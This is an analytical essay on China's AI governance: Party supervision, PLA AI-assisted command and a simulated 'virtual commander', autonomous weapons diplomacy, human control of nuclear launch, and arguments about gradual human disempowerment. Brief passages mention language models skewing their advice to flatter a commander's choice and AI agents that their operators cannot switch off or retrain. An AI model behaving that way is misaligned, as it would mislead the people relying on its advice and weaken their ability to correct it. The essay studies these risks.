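A Party rule of January 2026 on supervising the heads of Party organisations has the same limit. It requires regular talks in which a superior confronts each head with their failings. The provincial Party secretary questions the city secretary, who questions the county secretary, but Xi has no superior to question him.

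Li Xi's report lists three weaknesses in the Party's supervision: superiors are too distant, colleagues are too soft, and subordinates find it hard to supervise their superiors. Software that lets provincial officials see what their counties are doing helps with the first. To help with the third, the software would have to let county inspectors flag a member of the Politburo. Xi Jinping has removed people of that rank, including generals, but no algorithm is known to have helped.

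## Military command

Xi Jinping has removed most of the generals who sat with him on the Central Military Commission. Over the same years, the PLA has been trying out AI that helps commanders plan and decide. Some foreign analysts argue that China's leaders may want AI to make up for commanders they don't trust. This argument is hard to reconcile with the published writing of Chinese officers, who say that no machine may take a commander's place.

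### Intelligentization and the "command brain"

The PLA divides its modernisation into three overlapping phases. Mechanization supplied modern ships, tanks and aircraft, and informatization linked them through data networks. Intelligentization adds AI to weapons, planning and command. In *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs*, Iida traces the idea through articles by Chinese officers and military academics, many of them in the PLA Daily, the armed forces' official newspaper. A 2019 government white paper on defence described intelligentized warfare as "on the horizon".

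The "command brain" comes from a PLA Daily article of January 2020 by Xu Chunlei and two co-authors. They wrote that computers had so far been external tools that collect information and pass it to a commander. A command brain would be an extension of the commander's brain, and people and machines would decide jointly. Suppose a general is choosing where to land troops. Today the staff might look up tides and enemy positions, then present two or three plans. A command brain would keep proposing and revising plans as the battle changed, and the general would react to them.

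Li Minghai, of the PLA's National Defense University, described a "cloud brain" that would connect scattered units and rebuild its network after a cyberattack. He wrote that if neural networks keep improving, AI might eventually make strategic decisions with no human involvement.

Yuan Yun and two colleagues at the Academy of Military Science, the PLA's main think tank, disagreed about strategy but were willing to hand over a good deal below it. They divided decisions by level in April 2019:

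| Level | What AI could decide | What people should decide |
|---|---|---|
| Tactical | Which targets to attack and when to fire, in air defence, missile defence and network defence | Cases that are politically sensitive, have special objectives or arise in a complex environment |
| Campaign | Part of the planning, target selection, and allocation of tasks and resources | The rest |
| Strategic | Nothing, though it may advise | Personnel, when to start and stop fighting, and the use of weapons that can kill on a large scale |

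These are newspaper opinions, not orders, and the PLA is some way from building what they describe. Nouwens (2025), in *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*, found that Chinese researchers regard AI-enabled command as a distant next step. They lack trustworthy data and skilled people, and they worry about bias and political risk. The PLA has not fought a major war for decades, so it hopes simulations will both train its officers and produce data for a command brain.

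### Faster decisions and the Party committee

The usual argument for automation is speed. Dong Jianmin wrote in another military newspaper in 2019 that the human brain cannot keep up with the volume of battlefield information, so commanders who rely on their own minds alone will decide too late. He thought the traditional chain of command, from headquarters down to the field, would stop working.

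Missile defence leaves little time for human approval. If a ship detects a missile 25 kilometres away, flying at 250 metres per second, its crew has 100 seconds before it hits. If three officers in turn each take 30 seconds to read a screen and approve the next step, the crew has ten seconds left to shoot the missile down.

Planning offers larger savings. According to a Reuters investigation carried by the Taipei Times, Chinese researchers said in May 2025 that a system using DeepSeek had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a job that would take human planners 48 hours. That allows the human planners only 17 seconds per scenario, too little time to study the terrain and forces in a battle, so the comparison can't be with careful staff work. But the system still produces far more than a commander can check. If it shows her the three options it ranks highest, it has rejected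 the other 9,997 without her seeing them. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, she is an uninformed superior, and real authority has passed to the software and to whoever decided how it ranks the options.

Party control has the opposite effect. The governing principle is that "the Party commands the gun", and only the Central Military Commission may mobilise the PLA.

The same principle applies inside each unit. A brigade has a commander and a political commissar of equal rank. The commander runs training and operations, while the commissar runs political work, which includes loyalty, discipline and morale. Both sit on the brigade's Party committee, usually with the commissar as secretary and the commander as deputy secretary. The committee makes important decisions collectively, and the commander carries out the military ones. In an emergency the commander may act first but must report to the committee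 afterwards.

This arrangement makes it harder for a commander to rebel or to make a reckless decision alone, but it also slows decisions. If a brigade's software finds an enemy missile launcher that will move in four minutes, a committee could hardly meet in time, so the commander would have to use the emergency exception. As fighting gets faster, commanders make more decisions under the exception, and the committee's role is increasingly limited to reviewing them afterward.

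The committee could approve rules in advance, as Hangzhou's transport officials do for traffic lights, specifying which targets the software may select and in which areas. The Party would keep formal authority over the rules but not over individual decisions. Yuan and colleagues' exception for politically sensitive cases would then be the hardest part to apply, because someone has to recognise that a case is sensitive before the software acts. For example, a patrol boat might belong to a country China is negotiating with that week but look like any other boat on a sensor.

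Party control can also be a reason to want AI. In *Codifying intelligentized warfare*, Mayer (2025) argues that a 2020 strategy textbook from the National Defense University presents AI as a way to speed up centralised decisions, not to let junior officers make their own. The essay is brief and gives little evidence for this reading, but the court platforms in Yibin and Jiangxi work in much the same way. A system that lets leaders in Beijing see what each brigade is doing would strengthen their position, regardless of how it affected brigade commanders.

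### What the PLA Daily has promised

The most systematic evidence on the PLA's official position comes from Lim (2026), *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*. Lim, who teaches international relations at Aoyama Gakuin University in Tokyo, collected more than 145,000 PLA Daily articles published between January 2018 and June 2026. About 57,000 of them concerned AI, command or Party control, and he searched the full text of these for combinations of Chinese keywords. He counted an article as affirming the commander's authority if it explicitly gave the final decision, or responsibility for it, to a person rather than a machine.

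| | 2018 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles mentioning AI, intelligentization or unmanned systems | 967 | 2,513 | 2.6 times |
| Articles asserting the commander's final authority | 45 | 153 | 3.4 times |
| Second row as a share of the first | 4.7% | 6.1% | |

So the message has become more common even as a share of the paper's growing AI coverage, but that share is an imperfect measure. Both counts come from the themed subset of 57,000 articles, and the second covers only articles that link AI with command. Many of the other articles presumably deal with subjects such as drone maintenance, where final authority would never come up. A better comparison would be with all the articles on AI and command. Lim reports that their number roughly tripled, so the share affirming the commander's authority rose by only about an eighth. The paper has kept repeating the promise as its interest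 in AI grew, but it hasn't become much more insistent.

The reasons they give are mostly professional. They argue that an algorithm can't have the final say because it can't bear the risks of war or answer for the result. The Star's *China's military warns that AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield* (2025) reports on an article that adds two more reasons: AI cannot reflect on its own actions, and a human decision guards against errors from a "black box". Lim found well over 20 times as much military language as language about Party control.

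That ratio is less striking than it looks, because Lim counted references to the commander, the battlefield and the chain of command as military language, and an article about a commander's authority will nearly always contain some of those words. He also warns against reading too much into it, because professional responsibility and Party control are not separate in the PLA. An officer who defends the commander's role may be defending the profession against political interference as well as against software. It's also possible that writers seldom argue for Party control because nobody writing in the paper is allowed to question it.

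The PLA Daily belongs to the Central Military Commission and publishes nothing without authorisation. Its articles can therefore show what position the commission has been willing to publish for eight years, but not what officers privately think or what a commander does with a plan on the screen and no time to write another.

*Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* (Takagi 2025) reviewed more than 370 PLA Daily articles and found both high hopes for AI and warnings about malfunctions, biased data and enemy manipulation. The South China Morning Post reported on a later article about sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with their users. The article warned that a model could distort its assessments to support what a commander had already chosen. The commander would still make the decision, but the model's advice would be worthless as a check on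 it. Liu and Li had the same worry about judges in Shenzhen.

### The virtual commander

In 2024 the journalist Stephen Chen reported in *Chinese scientists create and cage world's first AI commander* that a PLA laboratory had given an AI supreme command, though only in simulated wars. Jia Chenxing, a senior engineer at the National Defense University's Joint Operations College in Shijiazhuang, led the research team.

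The team wanted to test operational plans, of which the PLA has many for places such as Taiwan and the South China Sea. A large simulation needs someone in overall command to respond when the plan goes wrong. Senior commanders are few and busy, and can't spend their days fighting the same imaginary battle hundreds of times. The "virtual commander" takes their place. Casawi's *World's First AI Military Commander Developed and Confined in a Chinese Lab*, a fuller version of Chen's report, explains roughly how it works:

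1. It watches the simulated battle for new threats or signs that the plan is failing.
2. It searches its memory for a similar situation.
3. It adapts what it finds into a workable plan, without trying to calculate the best possible one.
4. It gives the orders, with nobody approving them, and learns from the victory or defeat.

The virtual commander imitates how experienced people decide under pressure. Its designers limited its memory to mimic human forgetting, so it discards some knowledge when the memory is full. Its default personality is that of a calm, seasoned strategist, but researchers can adjust it.

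The abstract of *Virtual commander's operational decision-making model based on thinking simulation* (Jia, Ming and Ge, 2025) presents the model as a component for simulations, built because existing ones had no commander capable of intelligent decisions. It doesn't propose the model for real operations. This is a simpler explanation for the model's confinement than the one in Chen's report, which cites the rule that only the Party's commission may mobilise the army. Calling the model "caged" suggests that it would otherwise be commanding troops, and nothing in the abstract supports that.

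The project is therefore weak evidence that the PLA means to delegate command, but it could still affect real decisions through the plans it tests. Suppose a fast landing wins 60 of 100 simulated battles under a bold virtual commander but only 35 under a cautious one, while a slow blockade wins 50 under either. The landing then looks better than the blockade only when the virtual commander is bold. The generals would still choose the plan, but an engineer who adjusted the commander's personality would have influenced their choice, perhaps without their knowing the setting existed.

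### Buying advice for officers

Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, published *China's AI Arsenal* in *Foreign Affairs* in March 2026. They write that China's political and military leaders don't trust the PLA's chain of command and fear that a fast-moving war would overwhelm it. They suggest that the PLA "may be tempted" to let decision-support software stand in for weak, inexperienced officers. They warn that relying too much on such systems could lead the PLA to misread an adversary's signals and make unsound decisions.

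Their evidence is a collection of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for bids that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. In a longer study of the same documents, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, describe requests for systems that would:

- display major events around the world and predict how they will develop;
- help commanders plan a response to such events;
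- combine intelligence from several sources according to a target's location;
- control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles.

Some requests also concern DeepSeek. ETO's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* mentions a request for a DeepSeek-based system to command a group of unmanned vehicles.

Like other procurement notices, the documents are good evidence of what parts of the PLA wanted to buy. Most of the budgets were small and many deadlines were only three to six months, which suggests the projects were prototypes. Probasco and colleagues don't know which projects succeeded or whether any unit uses the results, and they didn't count the requests that concerned decision support. Readers can't check the original documents because they are no longer online.

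The documents are much weaker evidence about motive. The requests that Probasco and colleagues quote describe what a system should do, not why officers need it. The United States, Israel and Ukraine have also built decision-support systems, and even an army with excellent officers would want help with thousands of satellite images. The claim about distrust comes from other research on the PLA, and the study repeats it with varying certainty. One passage states that the PLA views these systems as a way to compensate for its officers' perceived weaknesses, while another states only that it "may be particularly interested" in them for that reason.

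Leaders may distrust officers' competence or their loyalty, and the two problems call for different software. A system that suggests good plans could help an inexperienced general, but a disloyal general could ignore it. To guard against disloyalty, leaders would need a system that reports on the general or sends orders to his subordinates without going through him. Nouwens writes that if corruption among senior officers continues, leaders might turn to AI-enabled command to overcome potential disloyalty.

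### A commission of two

The purges have made both kinds of distrust more plausible. Five of the seven people who joined the commission in 2022 have been purged. The dates come mainly from Asia Society's *IBB Elite Politics* (2026).

| Member | What happened |
|---|---|
| Xi Jinping, chairman | Remains |
| Li Shangfu | Purged in October 2023 |
| Miao Hua, head of political work | Purged in November 2024 |
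| He Weidong, vice-chairman | Purged in October 2025 |
| Zhang Youxia, first vice-chairman | Under investigation from January 2026 |
| Liu Zhenli, chief of the Joint Staff Department | Under investigation from January 2026 |
| Zhang Shengmin, head of discipline | Remains, as vice-chairman since October 2025 |

Zhang Youxia formally lost his seat in August 2026, according to CNA's *China removes ex-top general Zhang from Central Military Commission* (2026). He and Liu were the last two members with substantial operational experience. Lim notes that Zhang Shengmin has never commanded troops in the field, and that the post of chief of the Joint Staff, who plans operations, had not been vacant since the Cultural Revolution. CNA's *What China's new PLA leaders reveal about Xi's unfinished military rebuild* (2026) reported in August that many senior posts lower down appear to have only acting or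 unconfirmed holders.

Lim argued that same month that Xi could refill the commission at a single meeting of the Party's Central Committee, and that because he had not done so, he could evidently tolerate the vacancies. The Central Committee met in October and added nobody to the commission. IANS's *Empty seats at China's plenum hint at how Xi will remake elite* (2026), published on 7 November, still called Zhang Shengmin the only remaining vice-chair.

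This fits Lim's argument but doesn't prove it. The October meeting was not called to make appointments, and the commission's term ends in autumn 2027, when a new one is expected, according to NPR's *China's military promotes 2 new generals after anti-corruption purge thins ranks* (2026). Xi may be waiting until then, or may not yet have found generals he trusts. The Taiwanese news site Newtalk reports that Hung Yao-nan, a scholar at Tamkang University in Taiwan, thinks Xi is leaving the seats empty on purpose and is turning a collective body into one where the chairman decides alone.

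Two people can study fewer proposals than seven, and neither of these two has planned a campaign. More of the real authority over war plans has therefore probably moved to whoever prepares them. That could be Xi's personal staff, acting officers in the Joint Staff Department or, in time, software. The purges make software more attractive, but they are not evidence that anyone has chosen it.

The timing also weakens the idea that the PLA turned to AI because of the purges. The officers Iida studied were writing about command brains by 2020, before Xi had appointed this commission. The PLA published its 9,000 requests before the end of 2024, when only two of the five members had been purged. Leaders may have doubted their commanders long before removing them, but the requests can't have been a response to the later loss of Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli.

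Lim has a different objection. He accepts that Xi may be betting on AI but finds almost no support in the PLA Daily for replacing commanders with it, and concludes that Xi would be imposing the change on an army that officially holds that commanders are irreplaceable. But Xi chairs the commission that owns the newspaper, so he could have stopped its articles years ago if they contradicted his plans.

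The articles and the substitution thesis may be compatible. The writers promise that a commander will have final authority and bear the responsibility. That promise would technically be met even if a poorly trained general approved whatever plan the system ranked first. Real authority would then move to the system while formal authority stayed with the commander, and a search for statements about who has the final say could not detect the change.

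### False reports as input

Lim's second objection is stronger, because it would hold even if every officer welcomed AI. Decision-support software needs data on how many vehicles work, how much fuel is in store and how well each unit has trained, and much of this data comes from officers. If they have watched their superiors disappear, they have reason to report good news, and the software will base its calculations on those reports.

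Suppose ten brigades have 100 armoured vehicles each, of which 70 work, and every brigade reports 90. The software plans with 900 vehicles when there are 700. If an operation needs 800, the software will recommend going ahead. Human planners working from the same reports could make the same mistake, but a chief of staff who had known these brigades for years might take a fifth off their figures, arrive at 720 and advise against the attack. Software could learn to make that correction only from records of how many vehicles actually worked, and those records are missing. Its output still looks precise, and the purges have removed people with the experience to correct it.

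The commission itself evidently sees false reporting as a problem. Disciplinary rules it issued at the end of 2025 warn against "false war-preparedness" and "fabricated training results". The term for data fabrication appeared in PLA Daily six times in 2025 and 24 times in the first half of 2026. The newspaper's writers also discuss training data knowledgeably. Lim counted about 340 articles that connect AI with data quality or related subjects, including one warning that skewed data could lead a model to fire at secondary targets.

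Lim tried several sets of keywords but found no article connecting the two subjects by saying that officers under political pressure might file false reports and so corrupt the military's AI. He suggests that nobody may have made the connection, or that nobody can publish it because it would blame the chairman's own campaign. He doesn't claim to know which. The second explanation seems more likely, because it is easy to see that false reports produce bad data, and the paper's writers know both subjects well. In that case, officers could be discussing the problem in classified meetings. Lim replies that an army that can't name a problem in its own press can't debate it or spread a remedy there. That is true, but the PLA has other ways to issue instructions.

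No public evidence shows that a false report has misled a Chinese military AI system. Lim's argument rests on officers' incentives and the commission's own complaints, which make it plausible but don't show how large the effect is.

Lim's argument applies only to software that relies on what people report. Systems that mainly use sensor data, such as those that recognise ships in satellite images or track submarines by sound, are much less exposed to inflated readiness reports. Many of the requests that Probasco and colleagues describe are for such systems. On Lim's reasoning, the purges should do little harm to the PLA's ability to find targets and more to its ability to judge whether it is ready for war.

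The exemption is probably a little too generous, because people still have to test a targeting system and report the results. An officer who would fake a training result could fake a test result too. Chinese experts cited in CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* worry that the PLA's testing and evaluation are not rigorous enough, which would make faked results harder to catch.

Lim doesn't consider that sensors could also help expose false reports. Zero Trust used satellite images to check whether a village had built the road it claimed. The PLA could similarly compare a brigade's reported readiness with its fuel use or the number of its vehicles that left the depot that month. Ten brigades that each claimed 90 working vehicles but never moved more than 70 would quickly stand out. Officers would have strong reasons to resist such a system, or to fake activity by moving broken vehicles on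 trailers. A commander who expected punishment for honestly reporting 70 working vehicles might now be punished automatically.

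## Autonomous weapons and nuclear launch

An officer still gives the order when the army uses planning software, but some weapons can attack without a human order. The PLA Navy's ships carry guns that can shoot down an incoming missile automatically, and since the 1990s China has owned drones that pick their own targets. Chinese diplomats have taken positions that would allow many such weapons. But Xi has personally agreed that people should decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

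### What China would ban

Governments discuss autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as landmines. Its members decide by consensus, so a single objector can block a new rule. China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), written for the treaty's expert group, proposes that countries prohibit "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and regulate "acceptable" ones. It lists five basic characteristics of an unacceptable weapon and suggests a legal ban on weapons that have all five, similar to the existing ban on blinding lasers.

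Suppose an officer sends a drone carrying explosives to look for armoured vehicles in an area ten kilometres across. Its software compares the camera's view with stored images, picks a vehicle and attacks without anyone's approval. The officer can call the drone back by radio at any time.

| China's characteristic | Does the drone have it? |
|---|---|
| Carries enough explosive or other means to kill | Yes |
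| No human intervention or control during the entire task | No, the officer chose the area and can step in |
| Impossible to stop once started | No |
| Kills regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets | No, it looks for armoured vehicles |
| Learns by itself and gains abilities beyond what people expected | No, its software is fixed |

The drone selects its human targets, but it has only one of the five characteristics a weapon needs to fall under the ban. It would also have to be beyond all human control, attack anything it encountered and learn new abilities on its own. Few armies would want such a weapon, because it would endanger their own troops. The laws of war already forbid attacks that don't distinguish soldiers from civilians, so the ban would add little and require China to give up almost nothing.

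The drone would probably count as acceptable, since an acceptable weapon can have "a high degree of autonomy" if people can suspend it at any time and it complies with the laws of war. But if the officer supervises 50 such drones and each finds a target every ten minutes, they attack every 12 seconds on average. The officer still has the formal authority to stop any of them, but in practice the software controls most attacks.

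Some weapons fit neither category. The Harpy, a drone that China bought from Israel in the 1990s, circles until it detects a radar and then dives on it. The original version works without an operator after launch, so it doesn't meet the requirement that people can suspend an acceptable weapon at any time. But it isn't unacceptable either, because it attacks only radars and doesn't learn. The officer's drone would also fit neither category if an enemy jammed its radio link and it kept attacking.

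There is a reasonable case for a narrow ban. In its paper, China argued that autonomy in one part of an attack doesn't necessarily make the attack indiscriminate, and that general restrictions could weaken legitimate defence. A broad ban might cover guns that protect a ship's crew from missiles. China also asked for more specific criteria for autonomy and learning, so the list may change. But its proposal would let each country choose its own measures for acceptable weapons. China also treated autonomy in reconnaissance drones as harmless, even though a gun crew may fire at whatever such a drone reports.

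### Votes and statements in 2025 and 2026

In October 2025, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs supported negotiating a binding agreement "when the conditions are mature" and called the convention the most appropriate forum. In a working paper the next month, China (2025) called the convention's role "irreplaceable".

That autumn China abstained when the General Assembly's disarmament committee voted on a resolution on autonomous weapons. The United Nations voting record shows 156 countries in favour, eight abstaining and five against, including Russia and the United States. The final text, the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), affirms that international law applies to these weapons. The full Assembly adopted it in December by 164 votes to six, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee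 2025* (2025).

In February 2026, China and the United States declined to sign a declaration on military AI at a summit in Spain. In September, 128 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) quotes Lex International, which funds work on the issue, as naming the United States, Russia, India and Israel "amongst the key opponents" of treaty negotiations. China is not on that list, but the list may not be complete.

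The convention's members met in Geneva in November and agreed to talk for two more years and develop regulations by 2028, a weaker result than campaigners wanted. Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weaker result to Russian opposition. A month earlier, 163 states had backed another Assembly resolution, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, but the convention requires consensus, so even a majority that large can't settle anything there. While Russia objects, China can keep supporting a future treaty without having to accept or block one.

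### What China has built

Much of what people say about Chinese autonomous weapons comes from parades, trade shows and tenders. These are much better evidence that a weapon exists, or that someone wants one, than of who decides when it fires.

| Status | Examples | Evidence that it chooses targets |
|---|---|---|
| In service | Ships' anti-missile guns, such as the Type 1130; anti-radar drones such as the Harpy | Good, but only for one narrow class of target |
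| Tested | A truck that launched small attack drones from 48 tubes in 2020; Jiutian, a large drone meant to release smaller ones, which first flew in December 2025 | The tests showed launching and flying |
| Displayed or advertised | Blowfish helicopter drones; four-legged "robot wolves"; the P60, a vehicle that uses DeepSeek | Mostly makers' claims |
| Requested | Software to control more than 80 aircraft; robot dogs that scout in packs | Shows what a unit wanted |

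Mark Esper, then the US defence secretary, said in 2019 that Chinese manufacturers were advertising drones capable of full autonomy, including lethal strikes. Such advertisements may describe features that work only in demonstrations. Norinco, the state-owned arms company that unveiled the P60 in February 2025, said the vehicle could carry out combat-support operations by itself at 50 kilometres an hour. Driving autonomously across a battlefield doesn't involve choosing whom to attack.

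The robot wolves appeared in the Beijing parade of September 2025, and Chinese officials said the equipment on show was in active service. If so, the machines themselves belong in the first row, but the parade did not show whether their software is allowed to open fire without a soldier's approval.

The word "swarm" is similarly ambiguous. Software can keep 80 aircraft from colliding and divide a search area among them while a person approves every target. It could also match each aircraft to a target and order the attack. A request for software to control 80 aircraft could be for either. No public record shows a Chinese swarm choosing and attacking people by itself, but outsiders have had little chance to see what these systems would do in a war.

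A 2020 paper from the Stanley Center, an American policy institute, described autonomous weapons as not very intelligent and autonomous attack as "usually the last option". It made an exception for cyberspace and the electromagnetic spectrum, where people can only rely on machines. If an enemy jammer changes frequency hundreds of times a second, for example, no officer can choose each response. According to the paper, autonomous combat would become common as sensors and algorithms improved.

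### The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons

Xi and Joe Biden, then the US president, met in Lima on 16 November 2024. The White House announced afterwards that the two leaders had "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Britain, France and the United States had made a similar commitment in 2022, but China had not.

The statement has no legal force. It is one sentence in a meeting summary, and it doesn't define human control or provide a way to check whether either side complies. Biden left office two months later. The statement also covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, so either country could let AI detect an attack, assess it and recommend a response, as long as a person gives the order. Its main value within China may be that any officer who proposed automatic launch would be contradicting Xi.

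A year later, Mexico sponsored a broader resolution at the United Nations. The resolution, reprinted in the NPT Briefing Book's *80th Session of the UN General Assembly* (2026), demands human control and oversight of the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons, including any that use AI. In committee, 115 countries voted for it, eight voted against and 44 abstained. China abstained, while the United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against.

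The committee held separate votes on only two paragraphs, and neither contained the demand for human control. China could therefore have declined to support the text because it disliked other parts, even though Xi had already accepted that principle. The three Western governments that had promised human control could have voted against the text for the same reason. Japan said it abstained because AI offers opportunities as well as risks, according to the United Nations transcript *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025). Switzerland voted in favour but thought the text should have said more about how AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war.

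The resolution also covers more than the Lima promise. A country could keep that promise with a fully automatic warning network, as long as a leader made the final choice, but the resolution demands human oversight of the network too. China may have wanted to avoid that wider commitment.

### Fewer minutes to decide

China has promised since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first. Its Ministry of Foreign Affairs restated in April 2026 that these weapons are a means of strategic deterrence and that using them to fight a war is "unrealistic and extremely dangerous". For decades China kept most of its warheads apart from their missiles and planned to retaliate after an attack, which gave its leaders hours or days to decide.

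The US Defense Department has reported that China is moving towards "early warning counterstrike", which means launching its missiles while the enemy's are still in the air. In its December 2025 report, the department wrote that Chinese infrared satellites can reportedly detect a missile within 90 seconds of launch and that a command centre receives the alert within three to four minutes. The department has an interest in stressing the Chinese threat, but its claim is consistent with China's construction of more than 300 missile silos. An enemy knows where silos are, so the missiles inside are safer if China can launch them before an attack arrives.

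A missile from the United States takes about 30 minutes to reach China. If the alert takes four minutes, and sending the order and launching take another six, China's leaders have 20 minutes to decide. A missile from a submarine closer to China might arrive in 12 minutes, which would leave them two minutes, enough time to do little except accept or reject what the warning system reports.

Even a very accurate warning system can produce mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose it detects every real attack and gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years. If the chance of an attack on an ordinary day is one in a million, a million such days would bring one real alarm and about 100 false ones, so about 99% of alarms would be false. In a crisis so severe that the daily chance of attack was one in 100, about 99% of alarms would be real. Whoever interprets an alarm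 therefore has to judge how likely the enemy is to attack that day, which a satellite can't measure.

In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, decided that it was a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve many more. Software trained to recognise launches might have been more accurate, but if it had reported 99% confidence, Petrov might have found it harder to disagree.

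AI could also give leaders more time to decide. Better analysis of satellite data might rule out a false alarm in seconds, which was the kind of benefit Switzerland had in mind. China could also depend less on warning by relying more on submarines and mobile launchers that can survive an attack.

No public evidence shows that China uses AI to recommend a nuclear launch. If it did, Xi and the one general left on his military commission would find it hard to question the advice in two minutes.

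### Why the two ends differ

One explanation is that leaders keep control of whatever could end their rule. A mistaken nuclear launch could destroy the Party and much of the country, whereas a drone that destroys the wrong truck is no threat to Xi. This would explain why Xi personally endorsed human control of nuclear weapons, while Chinese diplomats proposed a ban on autonomous weapons that would affect very few of them.

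Another explanation is that militaries automate narrow, fast tasks first. A ship's gun has to recognise a fast incoming object and fire within seconds. Deciding whether to start a nuclear war involves guessing an enemy's intentions, and there is almost no data for training a system to do that.

Most of the evidence fits both explanations, because the narrow, fast tasks in war mostly don't threaten a ruler. Nuclear retaliation is a better test. If speed alone led to automation, a two-minute deadline would be a strong argument for automatic launch, yet China has publicly accepted that a person should decide. That favours the explanation based on the leaders' survival, although the other explanation may also fit, because a launch decision is fast but not narrow.

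Other countries' behaviour weakens the idea that this has much to do with Party rule. American warships have carried automatic anti-missile guns since about 1980, and the elected governments of the United States, Britain and France also promise to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons. Leaders of any kind have reason to fear starting a nuclear war by mistake.

Leaders may also turn to automation because they fear for their own survival. Soviet leaders worried that an American strike would kill them before they could respond, so in the 1980s the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a partly automatic system for ordering retaliation. Officers in a bunker still had to take the last step. A leader who doubts that his generals would obey a launch order might also want such a system, though he would have to trust the people who built and maintained it.

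The difference between tasks therefore explains fairly well who decides at the lower end of military force, while the harm a mistake could cause explains more at the upper end. Neither factor guarantees that humans will have meaningful control of nuclear weapons in practice, which depends partly on whether China builds a force that can wait to see if an alarm is real or one that has to launch within minutes.

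## Whether an insulated ruler is under less pressure to delegate

Xi has agreed that people should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and no election or court forced him to. A ruler whom voters can't remove may be freer than an elected leader to leave other decisions to people too. That depends on why governments hand decisions to AI.

### Why states might stop needing people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could permanently lose control of their future without any AI seizing power. People now influence governments and markets by voting and choosing what to buy. Their work also gives them influence, because institutions that depend on it have to keep them alive, educated and fairly willing to cooperate. If AI did the work better and more cheaply, institutions would have less reason to serve people, and votes and purchases would gradually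 count for less too.

States depend on people in three main ways:

- **Taxes:** Most governments live on what their citizens earn, so they gain from having educated and productive citizens.
- **Security:** Police officers and soldiers can refuse an order, or stand aside while others overthrow the government.
- **Law:** Officials and judges use their own judgement when they apply the rules.

The first of these is already weaker in states that live on oil revenue, which need less from their citizens and tend to give them less say. Kulveit and colleagues expect a state that lived on AI profits to behave similarly.

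Kulveit and colleagues don't exempt autocracies from the pressure to delegate to AI. Even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its security forces, and the fear of a coup or an uprising restrains its rulers. It also has the same reasons as other states to adopt AI: competition with foreign powers, cheaper administration and tighter control. Software that its owners can control doesn't take bribes, build a personal following or refuse orders out of conscience. Kulveit and colleagues expect decision-makers who resist these pressures to lose out eventually to those who don't.

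### The case that a ruler can refuse

The objection to this prediction runs as follows:

1. Competition forces leaders to delegate only if it removes those who refuse. A slow company loses its customers, and an inefficient government loses the next election.
2. A ruler who faces no elections and controls appointments doesn't lose power in this way.
3. He can therefore put up with slower or worse administration.
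4. He also has a reason to keep decisions, because making them is a large part of what power is.
5. So he can refuse to delegate whenever delegation would threaten him.

Tom Davidson makes a related argument in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He accepts that most citizens could lose their influence, but doubts that people with formal power over the state, such as Xi and Donald Trump, would lose theirs. These people are few, they deal with one another repeatedly, and they could ask truthful AI advisers to warn them of danger. Davidson therefore expects power to end up with a small group, provided that AI does what its owners want. On this view, a ruler could delegate nearly all the work to AI and still be in charge, so he wouldn't need to refuse to delegate.

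*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) gives autocrats a reason to be wary of AI. Authoritarian states rely on threats, and nobody can frighten an AI agent into confessing or obeying. This matters most for agents that their operators can't reliably switch off or retrain. A city doesn't need to threaten a traffic-light program, because it can replace the program.

### What China's record offers in support

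The Party's control of appointments fits the second step, because no rival party can promise faster licences and replace a leadership that insists on human review.

The army offers some support for the third step. Lim cites an estimate that barely a fifth of the PLA's key leadership posts have permanent holders and nearly half have interim ones, which would leave roughly three in ten empty. Few companies could run like that for long. But the PLA isn't fighting a war, so the full harm may not be visible yet. Lim also suggests that Xi may regard the military commission as increasingly ceremonial, since authority over operations runs through him and his personal staff. If so, the vacancies at the top matter less to him than they seem to.

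China's leaders can also restrict a technology. According to *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, such scenarios assume uninterrupted AI progress, but a government with enough power might interrupt it. In 2021 the authorities banned cryptocurrency trading and mining. Yu describes officials steering state-linked data centres away from chips made by the American company Nvidia and towards Chinese ones, although imported chips still dominate the most advanced uses. The leaders evidently accept worse performance in return for a more secure supply. But they are replacing foreign chips so that China can build more AI of its own, which does not suggest that they want to do without it.

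### Pressures that don't come from voters

Rivalry with the United States puts pressure on a ruler however he came to power. An army that decides too slowly can lose a battle, and Xi's control of the Central Committee wouldn't prevent that. American restrictions on chip exports have added to the pressure.

Economic growth is another pressure. The Five-Year Plan for 2026 to 2030 relies on innovation, and Yu reports that provinces and cities compete to attract talent and invest in AI and other favoured industries. The State Council has also set targets for AI adoption. So even if nobody can replace Xi for adopting AI too slowly, a mayor who hesitates may lose a promotion to one who doesn't. The objection's second step is true of the ruler but not of the cadres under him, who make most of the decisions that software could take over.

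A ruler who is safe from voters may still fear that his generals will overthrow him or that his officials will quietly ignore him. This makes software that reports on subordinates, or does part of their work, attractive to him. Chinese courts and discipline inspectors already use such software to move authority upwards, and some analysts think the army may want it to make up for commanders whom leaders don't trust. An elected leader has less to fear from a coup, so in this respect an autocrat may be under more pressure to adopt AI.

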